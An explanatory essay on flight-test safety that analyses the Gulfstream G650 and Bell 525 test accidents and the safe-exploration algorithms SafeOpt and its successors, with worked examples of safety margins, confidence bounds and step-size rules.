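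The rule allows a vertical dive at 9,000 feet. Gray calculated that an aircraft pulling out of that dive at 5 g recovers with height to spare at Mach 0.9, but at Mach 1.6 hits the ground while still descending at 63 degrees. Even a 9 g recovery from a vertical dive at Mach 1.6 takes about 13,000 feet, which surprised many experienced testers.

Time safety margin is how long an aircraft can continue at the worst point of a dive before the planned recovery can no longer save it. The worst point combines the lowest height with the fastest descent, and planners must assume the least favourable conditions that the test plan allows. For an aircraft descending at a constant rate, the margin is

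$$\text{TSM}=\frac{h-\Delta h}{\dot h}$$

where h is the height above the ground at the worst point, Δh the height the recovery needs and ḣ the rate of descent.

An aircraft diving vertically at Mach 1.6 loses roughly 1,650 feet per second at these heights. If the pilot plans to begin the recovery at 20,000 feet and needs 13,000 feet to complete it, the margin is 7,000 feet, or about 4.2 seconds. The planned starting height already allows for normal reaction time, so the 4.2 seconds are for unplanned delay.

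The Edwards method sets the boundary for routine recoveries at 8 seconds, and others at 4 seconds for medium risk, 2.5 for high and 1.5 for exceptionally high. The last three boundaries came from earlier tests of automatic systems that stop fighters from hitting the ground. To keep an 8-second margin in the example, the pilot would have to start recovering by 26,200 feet. The planners can turn this into a stop criterion by writing a minimum height and a maximum dive angle into the test card.

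Before the accident, the F-22 team had been starting split-S manoeuvres at Mach 1.6 and about 25,000 feet. In a split-S, the pilot rolls upside down and pulls toward the ground. The pilots intended to dive no steeper than about 45 degrees, but according to Gray, nobody worried much about what would happen if one of them pulled all the way through. Meanwhile, crews of the C-17, a large transport aircraft, had to build up gradually to 20-degree dives at 3,000 feet, which he considers overcautious. The calculation can therefore justify removing restrictions as well as adding them.

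The formula assumes that the dive does not get worse during the delay. In a split-S, the dive may become steeper and faster, so each second of delay can use up more than one second of margin. Gray developed a second calculation for such cases. Demsher also tells boards to examine the assumptions behind the number, including how complicated the recovery is, and not to rely on the number alone.

### The cost of review, and what it can miss

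In the handbook's ideal timetable, the team requests a review 40 days before the first flight. The reviewers receive the documents a week later, and the board meets 28 days before the flight. The commander signs 3 to 14 days before the flight. Large or complicated programmes take longer. Urgent ones can combine the technical and safety reviews but can't skip either.

Tests with negligible risk can go through a shorter process. A 2014 Air Force policy set the limit at an expected accident cost of $600, such as a 1 percent chance of $60,000 in damage. Envelope expansion doesn't qualify if the wing is responsible for the aircraft, however small the next step is.

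All this takes the team weeks of writing and waiting. The delay gives the team an incentive to describe a major change as minor, which is a good reason to have someone else classify it.

A more serious objection is that a team can complete the whole process and still miss the danger. Independent reviewers were checking dive plans at Edwards before Cooley's accident. Gray writes that the planning depended almost entirely on the pilots' experience and on what the reviewers and commanders expected. The reviewers may have had nothing to gain from a particular test, but they had learned to judge dives much as the pilots did, and another reviewer with the same background might well have made the same mistake. Calculating the recovery height would have exposed the problem.

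Margins can also disappear after a good review. *Zero Margin*, a talk on flight-test safety that draws a parallel with the Challenger space shuttle accident, describes programmes that start with large margins, expand the envelope slowly and have enough time to study the data. It calls the loss of those margins a "sinister yet natural process". The three-year review at Edwards partly guards against complacency, but a fast programme can use up its margins in much less time than that.

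In the parachute test, the 5-knot crosswind limit helps keep the aircraft on the runway, as long as somebody measures the wind and calls off the test when it is too strong. Filling in a risk assessment and rating the risk as high doesn't by itself make a test safer.

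## Two fatal test flights: the Gulfstream G650 and the Bell 525

In both accidents, the crew was working outward through a planned series of test points while engineers on the ground watched the measurements. The G650's crew relied on a wrong prediction of the angle at which the wing would stall near the ground, although two earlier flights had produced data that contradicted it. The Bell 525 helicopter broke up because of a growing vibration that its manufacturer's computer model did not include.

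### A takeoff speed the G650 could not fly

Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off from a 6,000-foot runway. Meeting that guarantee depended on a speed called V2, which the aircraft must reach by the time it is 35 feet above the ground with one engine failed. A lower V2 allows a shorter runway. US rules set the minimum V2 at 1.13 times a reference stall speed, and Gulfstream chose that minimum.

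Gulfstream based this choice on its experience with an earlier jet, the GIV. Engineers on that programme had started from the lowest speed at which the aircraft could leave the ground and worked forward to V2. The result was slightly below the legal minimum, so they took the minimum and worked backward from it. Gulfstream assumed the same would be true of the G650. But in 2002 the FAA had changed the definition of the stall speed and lowered the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.13. According to the NTSB, working forward from the G650's own test data would have given a V2 above the new minimum.

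In the first round of takeoff tests, the G650 was consistently too fast at 35 feet. In February 2011, Gulfstream spent a day trying different ways of pulling the nose up. The best was an abrupt pull of 70 to 75 pounds on the control column, close to or at the legal maximum of 75, but the aircraft was still about 3 knots too fast, and the test plan allowed only 2. After one run, the lead test engineer said that pulling harder would only make things worse. The pilot replied, "unless you make your V2 faster," but nobody formally considered raising V2, the target speed at 35 feet.

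Instead of correcting the model to match the flights, Gulfstream was adjusting the flying to match the model.

### Two rolls that were stalls

On November 16, 2010, during flight 88, a crew was measuring the lowest speed at which the G650 could leave the ground. The pilot, who would also command the fatal flight, raised the nose 3 degrees past its target. Just after liftoff, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the nose down, and they immediately repeated the test without trouble.

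The team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and that pilots should practise with easier takeoffs first. This explanation was correct but incomplete, because raising the nose too far can also stall the wing. Later that month he showed colleagues the data, in which the angle of attack peaked at 11.5 degrees. At the time, Gulfstream predicted that the wing would stall at 12.2 degrees near the ground, and nobody at the briefing asked whether the aircraft had stalled at a lower angle.

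The second roll came on flight 132, on March 14, 2011, during a takeoff with the right engine at idle. The nose reached 12 degrees, and about a second later the aircraft again rolled 8 degrees to the right. While still in the cockpit, the pilots called it a stall. The lead test engineer was worried about that too, but he pointed out that the angle of attack had reached only 11.5 degrees and that the model predicted no stall below about 13. He and the senior test pilot therefore blamed sideslip, made worse because the yaw damper, which suppresses side-to-side swings of the nose, was switched off. (Under the allowance then in use, the prediction should have been 12.2 degrees. That was also above 11.5, but by much less.)

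The engineers had the right explanation but dropped it because it conflicted with the model. After the accident, Gulfstream and the NTSB found that the right outer wing had stalled on both flights, at an angle of attack of 11.6 degrees on flight 88 and 11.0 degrees on flight 132. Flight 132 did have about 3 degrees of sideslip, which can make one wing stall before the other. Because sideslip was part of what happened, it was probably easier to accept as the whole explanation.

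The explanation also implied that the roll would not recur with the yaw damper working, which the team could check. The team stopped engine-out takeoffs until the damper was available and resumed them on the day of the accident. The first three that morning went without a roll, which may well have seemed to confirm the explanation.

Gulfstream had investigated similar events much more carefully on its two previous programmes. A GIV had stalled and struck its wingtip on the runway, and a GV had rolled more than 20 degrees and landed hard. Both happened during certification flights, in which the FAA takes part. The G650's rolls happened on company flights and caused no damage. The engineers seem to have investigated more closely when a flight ended badly, though flights that end safely provide equally good aerodynamic data. The NTSB concluded that the data from flights 88 and 132 were enough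 to work out the real stall angle before the accident.

### Moving the warning

The G650's permanent stall protection was still in development, so the test pilots relied on two warnings. A stick shaker vibrated the control column when the angle of attack got too high, and a mark on the main display showed the nose attitude at which the shaker would activate.

On March 7, a week before flight 132, engineers raised the shaker's setting from 85 to 90 percent of the wing's usable range because the shaker kept going off and spoiling takeoff tests. In the conditions of the final takeoff, the increase moved the warning from 11.6 degrees to 12.3. The head of the aircraft performance group told investigators she had not known that the increase removed almost half the margin to the predicted stall.

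The old setting would also have been too high on April 2, when the wing stalled at 11.2 degrees. But on flight 132 the angle of attack peaked at about 86 percent of the range, high enough to set off the shaker at its old setting but not at its new one. If the pilots had felt the column shake, they might have kept their first explanation.

Gulfstream also changed its stall prediction. A wing stalls at a lower angle near the ground than high up, and Gulfstream had allowed 2 degrees for this, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. In March, the lead test engineer cut the allowance to 1.6 degrees after analysing flight data. He apparently assumed that the wing's maximum lift was the same near the ground as in open air. The technical literature was divided on this, and the NTSB found the same view in a peer-reviewed paper from 2007. The wing stalled at 14.7 degrees in open air, so the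 new allowance put the predicted stall near the ground at 13.1 degrees. The actual reduction on the final takeoff was about 3.5 degrees.

Test teams are supposed to correct their models using flight data, but this correction made the model less accurate and less conservative, and nobody outside the test department checked the analysis behind it.

### April 2, 2011

Six days before the accident, the lead test engineer had the target nose attitude lowered from 10 degrees to 9 for takeoffs with 10 degrees of flap, a change that looked cautious. With its nose lower, the aircraft needed about 4 more knots to leave the ground, but nobody raised the takeoff speeds to match.

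The crew flew the morning's takeoffs in a sensible order, starting with 20 degrees of flap, the standard setting. They made four takeoffs on both engines and three with one engine at idle, then moved to 10 degrees of flap and followed the same sequence. All eleven completed takeoffs missed the target speed, by 4 to 12 knots. On the eleventh, the G650 left the ground at 135 knots and reached 35 feet about 8.5 seconds later at 145 knots. To meet the target of 136 knots, it would have had to gain only one knot during that climb.

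To hold the speed down, the crew spent less and less time at the 9-degree pitch target before raising the nose further. On the tenth takeoff, the pilot went past 9 degrees before the wheels left the ground, and the nose reached 11 degrees half a second after liftoff. The aircraft was 7 knots too fast, down from 12 on the previous run, and the lead test engineer called this "a lot better".

The day before, he had given the team a limit to prevent this, telling them to break off a takeoff if the nose reached 11 degrees early in the manoeuvre. The test cards gave the 9-degree target but not the 11-degree limit, and he had not said how long either one applied. The limit had to stop applying at some point, because the aircraft needs a higher nose attitude to climb at V2. Gulfstream's test pilots told investigators that they could exceed the target before liftoff if they needed to, while its performance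 engineers thought this was allowed only after liftoff. The crew mentioned the limit once, before the first takeoff.

Nobody in the telemetry trailer beside the runway was assigned to watch the aircraft's pitch. The head of the performance group thought the lead test engineer, who was on board running the test and monitoring the flight controls, was also watching it. After the tenth takeoff, an engineer in the trailer radioed that the pitch was a little high. The pilot explained that he was trying to capture V2, and the tests continued.

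On the twelfth takeoff, the pilot didn't pause at 9 degrees. The nose passed 11 degrees about a tenth of a second before the right wing stalled at 11.2. The shaker started 1.7 seconds after the stall, at a recorded 12.4 degrees, and less than half a second later the right wingtip touched the runway. The pilot pushed the column forward, as he should have, and the shaker stopped. But the angle of attack had fallen only to about 11.5 degrees, which was below the shaker's threshold but still above the stall angle. The aircraft kept rolling even though everything in front of the pilot indicated that he had recovered.

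The G650 ran off the runway, hit a concrete structure and burned. All four people on board survived the impact but died from the smoke and fire.

### Safeguards with a common source

On paper, the crew had several layers of protection.

| Safeguard | Where its value came from | On April 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target speed, V2 | The legal minimum, with speed increments from another Gulfstream jet for the earlier stages | Missed on all 11 completed takeoffs |
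| Predicted stall near the ground, 13.1° | Open-air stall angle minus 1.6° | The wing stalled at 11.2° |
| Stick shaker, 12.3° | A percentage of the open-air range, which engineers accepted because it was below 13.1° | Started 1.7 seconds after the stall |
| Pitch limit mark on the display | Same setting as the shaker | Showed a safe attitude while the wing was stalled |
| Briefed pitch limit, 11° | The two earlier rolls | Reached on the tenth takeoff without a halt |

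The prediction, the shaker and the display mark all depended on the same assumption about where the wing would stall, so they gave less protection than three independent safeguards would have. As an invented example, suppose each of three safeguards fails once in 100 dangerous situations. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. If they share a prediction that has a 1 in 100 chance of being badly wrong, they fail together once in 100, and adding a fourth warning based on the same prediction doesn't lower that rate.

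The shared number mattered even more because the crew could experiment with technique as long as the stick shaker didn't activate. *A Tragic First* (Howard and Donovan), an account by a Gulfstream project pilot and a test engineer, describes this as an "empirical approach with the Stick Shaker as the hard limit". The approach is reasonable when the limit is set independently of the model under test. A shaker set from the prediction can warn that the aircraft is close to the predicted stall, but not that the prediction is too high.

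The 11-degree limit came from what the aircraft had done, not from the stall prediction, and its value was about right. It was useless as a last-moment stop, because no pilot reacts in a tenth of a second, but on the tenth takeoff it was a good reason to break off and look at the data. The missed speeds and the pilots' first impression on flight 132 didn't depend on the stall prediction either. So the team had independent evidence, and each time somebody found a reason to set it aside.

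The NTSB points out that a team doesn't need to know the exact stall angle near the ground if its takeoff speeds are right, because the aircraft then stays well away from the stall. The accident would not have happened without both errors. The speed error came from a legal minimum and the stall error from a mistaken assumption about lift, but in trying to meet the unreachable speed, the pilots moved toward the angles at which the wrong stall prediction became dangerous.

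### The schedule

Gulfstream's application for a type certificate was valid for five years, until September 28, 2011, after which the aircraft would have had to meet newer rules. Development delays had left no spare time in the schedule. The lead test engineer was planning the takeoff tests, running them, analysing the data and writing the reports. About a week before the accident, he finished a draft report on the lowest liftoff speeds. The group that calculated the target speeds didn't review it until a month after the accident, although its data could have shown that the targets were too low.

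Two days before the crash, the FAA wrote to Gulfstream about its "overly aggressive schedule". The programme's head of flight sciences expected delays, but told investigators that management avoided extending the schedule because people would then "take it a little bit easier".

Gulfstream denied that schedule pressure contributed to the accident, but accepted that its ambitious schedule might have made people less willing to question assumptions or point out odd behaviour by the aircraft. That concession is hard to distinguish from what the company denied. The NTSB concluded that the pressure was real and that the company's procedures were too weak to counter it. A proper analysis of flight 132 would have taken time, whereas the sideslip explanation let the takeoff tests resume as soon as the yaw damper worked.

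### What counts as unexpected

Gulfstream stopped takeoff performance tests until December 2011. Its engineers built a simulation that included airflow computations for a wing near the ground. Those computations alone took over a million hours of processor time. The new V2 for the conditions of the final takeoff was 150 knots instead of 135. The company still met its 6,000-foot guarantee, partly by raising takeoff thrust by 5 percent. The stall warning now accounts for the aircraft's height above the ground. The G650 received its certificate on September 7, 2012.

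When takeoff tests resumed, engineers ran the simulation before each takeoff and compared the results with the flight in real time. If the aircraft accelerated too slowly, took too long to climb or handled abnormally, the team would stop and review the data. Anyone can also file an incident report about an "unexpected test result" that could lead to an unsafe condition, and the company may restrict further testing until it has investigated.

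Howard and Donovan see a difficulty with that rule, because unexpected results are "part of the reason why we test". A programme will never finish if every surprise stops the flying, but a team that decides case by case may treat another event like the one on flight 88 the same way it treated the first. Continuation criteria help, because any result outside a tolerance written beforehand counts as unexpected. An uncommanded roll is unexpected even without a written tolerance.

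But a better definition would not have been enough in 2011. As Howard and Donovan stress, the team had noticed both rolls, found what it believed was the root cause of each, and acted on it. Its standard for accepting an explanation was too low. A stricter test was available, since Gulfstream used one after the accident. Engineers put the recorded flight into a simulator, calculated the forces that should have acted on the aircraft, and subtracted them from the forces that must have produced its motion. This left a large push to the right, the sign of a stalled right wing. If sideslip had been the whole cause on flight 132, the same subtraction should have left almost nothing.

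Howard and Donovan also complain that hazard analyses and test cards have grown longer since the accident, are written "for the un-informed reader", and take more time to review before each flight. Their worry is fair because people skim long documents, but the missing pitch limit would have added only about one line to a card.

### The Bell 525's last test point

The Bell 525 is a twin-engine helicopter with electronic flight controls. On July 6, 2016, two Bell test pilots were simulating engine failures in the first prototype near Italy, Texas. This account follows the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

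A helicopter pilot's left hand holds the collective, which changes the angle of all the main rotor blades together. Raising it produces more lift but requires more power. If an engine fails at high speed, the other one can't supply enough power and the rotor slows down, so the pilot lowers the collective until the rotor speeds up again. To simulate this in the test, software reduced the two engines' combined power to that of one. The pilot deliberately waited about a second, then recovered to 103 percent of normal rotor speed. The crew was to stop the test if the rotor fell below 86 percent.

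The crew increased speed in steps, first in level flight at 102, 131 and 145 knots, then in shallow descents at 155, 160, 165 and 175. The final point was 185 knots, the highest speed permitted at the time. Recovery time grew from 3.4 seconds at 102 knots to 13 seconds at 175, and no written limit, including the stop limit, covered it. The pilot was also lowering the collective less, to 43 percent of its range at 165 knots, 51 percent at 175 and 58 percent at 185. Other Bell test pilots thought the crew was trying to avoid overspeeding the rotor or damaging the transmission. If so, the pilots' caution kept the rotor in its slow range for longer on each test.

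At 185 knots, the rotor slowed to about 91 percent, recovered to about 92, and stayed there. Within two seconds the helicopter began to shake six times a second.

### Two feedback loops

The shaking began in the main rotor, whose blades can swing slightly forward and back as they turn. In the "scissors" pattern, neighbouring blades move together and apart. This vibration had always died away quickly at full rotor speed. At 92 percent of full speed, its frequency was lower, a little over 6 cycles per second, and two other parts of the helicopter responded strongly to it.

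One was the pilot's arm. The seat shook him up and down, his hand moved the collective with it, and the collective changed the angle of the blades six times a second, which fed the vibration. The NTSB calculated that the control moved 0.2 inches, on average, for each g of seat acceleration. A simplified calculation shows what such a loop can do. Let a₀ be the vibration without feedback, k the stick movement per g, and A the extra vibration, in g, that one inch of stick movement produces. If the extra vibration arrives exactly in step with the original, the total is

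$$a=\frac{a_0}{1-kA}$$

If k is 0.2, the vibration would double when A is 2.5 and be ten times as large when A is 4.5. When A is 5, the formula has no finite answer, and the vibration grows until something else limits it. These values of A are invented, and the real timing was more complicated.

The other loop ran through the system that steadies the helicopter in gusts. That system sensed the shaking and tilted the rotor in a stirring motion to counter it, which made the scissors motion worse. The NTSB could not separate the effects of the two loops. Together, the loops drove the vibration at the pilot's seat to about 3 g.

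The crew could have escaped by lowering the collective further or by switching off the engine-failure software, which would have restored full power. Both were difficult in a cockpit shaking that hard. The displays were probably unreadable, and switching off the software meant hitting a button on a touch screen or turning a knob. A tone sounded for low rotor speed, but at least 21 other warnings used the same tone. Bell had planned a distinct tone but decided that flight tests could start without it.

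About 12 seconds into the test, an engineer in the control room noticed high engine vibration and called "knock-it-off", which the test director relayed by radio. The crew did not answer. The collective moved up twice, and the rotor slowed below 80 percent. The NTSB could not establish whether the pilot meant to move the collective. After about 21 seconds, the blades flapped so far that they cut off the tail.

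The cockpit recorder was not working, so nobody knows why the crew stopped lowering the collective at 58 percent or whether they tried to switch off the software. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Adverse Feedback Loops In Bell Crash* reports that the NTSB called for better recording on test flights.

### What the model and the tests left out

Bell had a computer model of how the helicopter's structure, airflow and controls affect one another. The model did not include the scissors vibration or the way vertical shaking moves a pilot's hand on the collective. Bell had built filters for the cyclic, the stick in the right hand, and had studied that control by putting pilots on a shake table, but only with sideways shaking. It never did the same for the collective, even though no earlier helicopter had a side-stick collective.

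Bell's engineers had reasons for this. Earlier helicopters had never needed a filter on the collective, and a filter that blocks fast movements can also delay the slower ones a pilot makes on purpose. One control engineer told investigators that even if Bell had modelled the airflow effect, it could not have checked the model without the data from the accident.

The flight tests had the same gap. Nobody had flown the 525 steadily at 90 to 100 percent rotor speed on one engine's power, because the designers expected pilots to pass through that range quickly. But the cockpit display showed the range in green, a colour scheme Bell had taken from its 429 helicopter. As with the G650's pitch limit, people had agreed on a number without agreeing on what it allowed. Some of the design team thought green meant a pilot could stay in the range, and others thought it didn't. They also disagreed about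 what "transient" meant. One engineer thought five seconds was already too long, but pilots of the 429 had stayed in much the same range for about 20 seconds without trouble.

Bell was right to monitor rotor speed, but its stop limit of 86 percent gave no protection against a vibration that started at 92 percent. The limit relied on the danger growing steadily as the rotor slowed, but the vibration weakened when rotor speed fell below 90 percent and came back when it rose toward 92.

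Bell had also removed a safeguard from the engine-failure software, which originally restored full power automatically if the rotor fell below 90 percent. Bell believed this would interrupt legitimate tests, and that a lower threshold was unnecessary because test flights are highly controlled. The first point is fair, since the rotor had slowed to as low as about 87 percent in some of the day's earlier tests. But none of them reached the stop limit of 86 percent, so an automatic exit there would not have interrupted them. On the last test, it would have restored power several seconds before the blades hit the tail, though it is impossible to say whether that would have been soon enough.

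Gulfstream had made a similar change when it raised the setting of its stick shaker. In each case, the team adjusted a protection that kept interfering with the tests. This is sometimes necessary because test crews have to fly outside the limits set for ordinary pilots. But it also removes a layer of safety just as the crew enters less familiar conditions, so the change should get at least as much review as a new test point.

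After the accident, Bell added a filter to the collective, changed the gust-correction filters, did the missing shake tests and put the vibration into its model. It also planned to restore an automatic exit, add the distinct warning tone, and test steady flight on one engine's power at 95 to 100 percent rotor speed, above the 92 percent at which the vibration began. *‘Severe vibrations’ caused in-flight breakup of Bell 525 prototype during OEI tests* (Johnson, 2018) reports that the accident halted flight testing for over a year. Australian Flying's *Relentless out in the cold as certification nears* (2026) described the helicopter as still on its way to certification in August 2026, ten years after the crash, whereas the G650 was certified 17 months after its crash.

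### A warning misread and a failure nobody had modelled

Gulfstream could have prevented its accident by analysing flights it had already made. Its model accounted for a stall near the ground but used the wrong angle of attack for it, and the data from flights 88 and 132 contained the correct one. More curiosity and a few weeks of work would probably have been enough to prevent the accident.

Bell's engineers would have had a harder time. The scissors vibration had appeared in two earlier tests, in steep turns at 145 to 152 knots, but the rotor was at full speed and the vibration soon died away. An engineer who studied those records closely would have seen a well-damped vibration, because the feedback through the pilot's arm and the gust correction grew dangerous only at a lower rotor speed. With hindsight, one of Bell's control engineers suggested that the team could have tested low rotor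 speeds at low airspeed first and then gone faster, which would have applied ordinary build-up to rotor speed, a variable nobody had thought to treat that way.

A team can't write a specific limit for a failure it hasn't imagined, but it can set limits based on what it has already seen. In the 525's earlier tests, the vertical acceleration never varied by more than 0.3 g either way. On the last test, the vibration at the pilot's seat passed 1 g about 10 seconds in, roughly two seconds before the engineer's call. An automatic alarm set slightly above 0.3 g would have gone off even earlier, and the team could have set it without knowing what a scissors mode was. An equivalent rule for the G650 would have halted testing after any uncommanded roll until someone had analysed the forces.

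Such limits produce false alarms. Vibration and loads usually rise with speed, and the 525's control room was already getting alerts about rotor and tail loads that everyone expected. A crew that has to stop for each alert will want the threshold raised, as Gulfstream's engineers did with the shaker. An early alarm helps only if the crew can still act on it, and by 10 seconds the 525's pilots may already have been unable to press the right button.

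## Algorithms that enlarge a safe set step by step

At Gulfstream and Bell, engineers judged case by case whether the results so far justified the next test point. Some machine-learning algorithms make this decision with a formula. The best known is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*.

SafeOpt looks for the best setting of a system by trying settings one at a time. Every trial, including those meant only to gather information, has to score at least a safety threshold. At the start, only one or a few settings are known to meet it. In electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, for example, therapists want the electrode pattern that activates the leg muscles most, but some patterns are painful, so they start from a tolerable one and move on to similar ones. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt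 for this use on a model fitted to 351 recorded stimulations in rats. It rarely picked a pattern below the threshold, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon did.

The settings currently shown to meet the condition form the safe set, the counterpart of a cleared envelope.

### The size of one step

SafeOpt admits a new setting x′ if the safe set already contains a setting x for which

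$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

Here ℓ(x) is the lowest value of the safety function at x consistent with the data, d is the distance between the two settings, and h is the threshold. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest rate at which the safety function can change. The rule takes the worst case at x, subtracts the largest possible fall between x and x′, and checks whether the result still meets the threshold.

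Suppose a flight-test team measures damping of 4.0 percent, give or take 0.5, and requires at least 1.0. Its engineers assume that damping falls by at most 0.05 percentage points per knot. The worst case is 3.5 percent, so the largest permitted step is

$$\frac{3.5-1.0}{0.05}=50\ \text{knots}$$

If the damping actually falls by 0.10 per knot from 3.5 percent, it ends at −1.5 percent and the aircraft is in flutter. With the correct rate, the formula would have allowed a step of only 25 knots. A better measurement would not have revealed the error, and halving the uncertainty to 0.25 would have made the permitted step 5 knots longer.

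With a correct L, the steps shrink automatically near the limit. The invented aircraft from the flutter section had 3.8 percent damping at 380 knots, and its fitted curve reached zero at 481. If that curve is right and the measurements are exact, an L of 0.05 allows a step of 56 knots, then 20, then 3. The test speeds approach 460 knots, where damping is exactly 1.0 percent, without anyone having to predict that limit. But damping fell from 4.6 to 3.8 percent over the last 40 knots, so engineers who estimate L from the last two readings get 0.02. The rule then allows a step of 140 knots, to 520, which is well past the flutter speed.

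### Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

SafeOpt calculates the worst case ℓ(x) with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting a predicted value and an uncertainty. The user first chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how closely the values at two settings are related. The relation is usually stronger when the settings are closer, so a measurement shifts the predictions for nearby settings and makes them more certain, but hardly affects distant ones.

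For a single exact measurement y, the prediction μ and its standard deviation σ at another setting are

$$\mu = m+\rho\,(y-m), \qquad \sigma = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation before the test, and ρ is the correlation between the two settings. Suppose the engineers expected damping of 3 percent with a standard deviation of 2, and then measured 4.0. If the kernel gives a correlation of 0.88 at a distance of 20 knots, the model predicts 3.9 percent there with a standard deviation of 0.95. At 40 knots, with a correlation of 0.61, it predicts 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1.6. With more measurements and with noise, the same calculation needs matrix algebra.

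The confidence interval is μ ± βσ, where a larger β means more caution. If β is 2, the lower end of the interval is 2.0 percent at 20 knots and 0.4 percent at 40 knots. Some later versions of SafeOpt leave out L and count a setting as safe if the lower end of its interval is above the threshold, which here would include 20 knots but not 40. The flutterometer also used a worst case, but derived it from a physical model of the aircraft, while a Gaussian process needs only a kernel and measurements.

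SafeOpt intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so its lower bounds never fall and the safe set never shrinks. This makes sense if the system stays the same, but a flight-test team must be able to withdraw a clearance, for example after a change to the control software.

### One round of SafeOpt

Suppose a robot controller has one adjustable gain, which can be set from 1 to 5. The score must be at least 1.0 and changes by at most 1.5 between neighbouring gains. Gains 1, 2 and 3 are in the safe set.

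| Gain | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Could be the best? | Could admit a new gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 | No | Yes |

1. Update the safe set. The lower bound at gain 3 is 1.8, and 1.8 − 1.5 is only 0.3, so gain 4 stays out. Starting from gain 1 or 2 gives an even lower value.
2. Find the gains that could be the best. Gain 1 scores at least 3.6, so any gain with an upper bound of 3.6 or more is still a candidate.
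3. Find the gains that could enlarge the set. For this step the algorithm is optimistic and uses the upper bounds. If gain 3 scored 3.4, gain 4 would be certain to score at least 1.9.
4. Choose the gain with the widest interval from both groups, which is gain 3.
5. Test it and update the model.

Suppose the test narrows the interval for gain 3 to 2.7 to 3.1. Since 2.7 − 1.5 is 1.2, gain 4 joins the safe set. If the model now puts gain 4 between 1.2 and 2.3, gain 4 can't be the best and can't lead to gain 5, so SafeOpt never tests it. No other gain can lead to gain 5 either, so SafeOpt next tests gain 2, the less certain of the two candidates for the best score.

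SafeOpt needs no separate rule for when to stop expanding the safe set and start improving performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) explains that the most uncertain settings usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so the early trials go almost entirely to expansion. Later, the algorithm switches between expanding and improving. The 2016 version also handles several safety functions at once, as an aircraft would need for damping, loads and control margins, and a new setting has to satisfy all of them.

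A flight-test team usually wants to clear a whole region rather than find one best point. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) is closer to this goal, because its algorithm expands the safe set before optimising.

### The guarantee, and the settings out of reach

The user chooses a failure probability δ, say 5 percent. If the assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − δ no trial in the entire run falls below the threshold. After a finite number of trials, the algorithm also returns a setting whose score is within a chosen distance ε of the best it could have reached safely. The number of trials needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε takes at least four times as many.

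The guarantee requires that the starting settings are safe, that the safety function never changes faster than L, and that the measurement noise has a known limit. It also requires a bound B on the function's norm, which is larger for functions that are bigger or wigglier than expected under the kernel.

SafeOpt compares its result only with settings it can reach by a chain of safe steps, because no algorithm with the same information could prove any others safe. If L is 0.05 per knot and the available speeds are 20 knots apart, SafeOpt needs damping of at least 2.0 percent at one speed to admit the next. It can therefore get stuck in a long range of safe speeds where damping is 1.5 percent. If the speeds were 5 knots apart, it would need only 1.25 percent and could continue.

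These algorithms cannot cross a truly unsafe region, however small their steps. On the Bell 525, the vibration was dangerous near 92 percent rotor speed and weaker below 90. An algorithm that started at full rotor speed and varied nothing else would never have got below 92 percent. It might have found a way around the dangerous region by also varying the airspeed, which is roughly what one of Bell's engineers suggested after the crash.

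*GoSafe* (2021) reaches separate safe regions by monitoring the robot during each trial and intervening if danger is near, a form of run-time assurance. Its safety depends on the intervention working. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also uses SafeOpt's expansion step, but applies it to the set of states a robot can visit in an unpredictable environment. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) applies it to the set of valid molecules that a generative model can design.

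### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt to tune a controller on a real robot. The robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone. SafeOpt tuned two gains that determine how strongly the drone reacts to its position error and its speed. In each trial the drone had five seconds to fly to a point one metre away and settle there, while overhead cameras tracked it.

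The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, including some that were certain to cause a crash. It started from a stable but poor controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues left out L, used the Gaussian process intervals directly, and set β to 2. The first few trials stayed close to the starting gains, later ones were more widely spaced, and the last ones clustered around the best combination. After 30 flights the drone moved smoothly and quickly to its target, and no flight scored below the threshold. A standard optimiser would have begun with the gains whose performance was most uncertain, which make the drone unstable.

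The threshold was a minimum score for how well the drone flew, on the reasoning that an unstable controller would score badly. This is a weaker check than measuring damping, because a drone can fly well while its controller is close to instability. Thirty flights is also a small sample. If each flight had an independent 5 percent chance of falling below the threshold, all 30 would still meet it about one time in five.

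### From settings to whole control policies

SafeOpt tunes a few numbers, such as controller gains, and judges each choice by a complete trial. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to whole control policies, which specify an action for every state the system can be in. The safe set now consists of states, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, so it resembles a flight envelope more closely than a set of gains does.

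Every state in this set must belong to the region of attraction. A system that starts in this region stays there and eventually returns to its goal, such as a pendulum balanced upright. To check this, engineers use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. A mechanical system's energy is often a good candidate. If v decreases at every time step, the system must end up at the goal.

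The engineers have a rough model of how the system moves, and a Gaussian process estimates the model's errors. The algorithm then calculates u(x), the highest value v could plausibly have one step after state x. Since a computer can't check infinitely many states, it checks a grid and requires some extra decrease to cover the gaps:

$$u(x) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau$$

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_Δv limits how much the change in v can differ between neighbouring states. Suppose v is 0.50 now, its worst-case next value is 0.45, and L_Δv is 3. If τ is 0.01, the next value must be below 0.47, so the state passes. If τ is 0.02, it must be below 0.44, so the state fails. With a finer grid, the algorithm can therefore prove more states safe, but it needs more computation.

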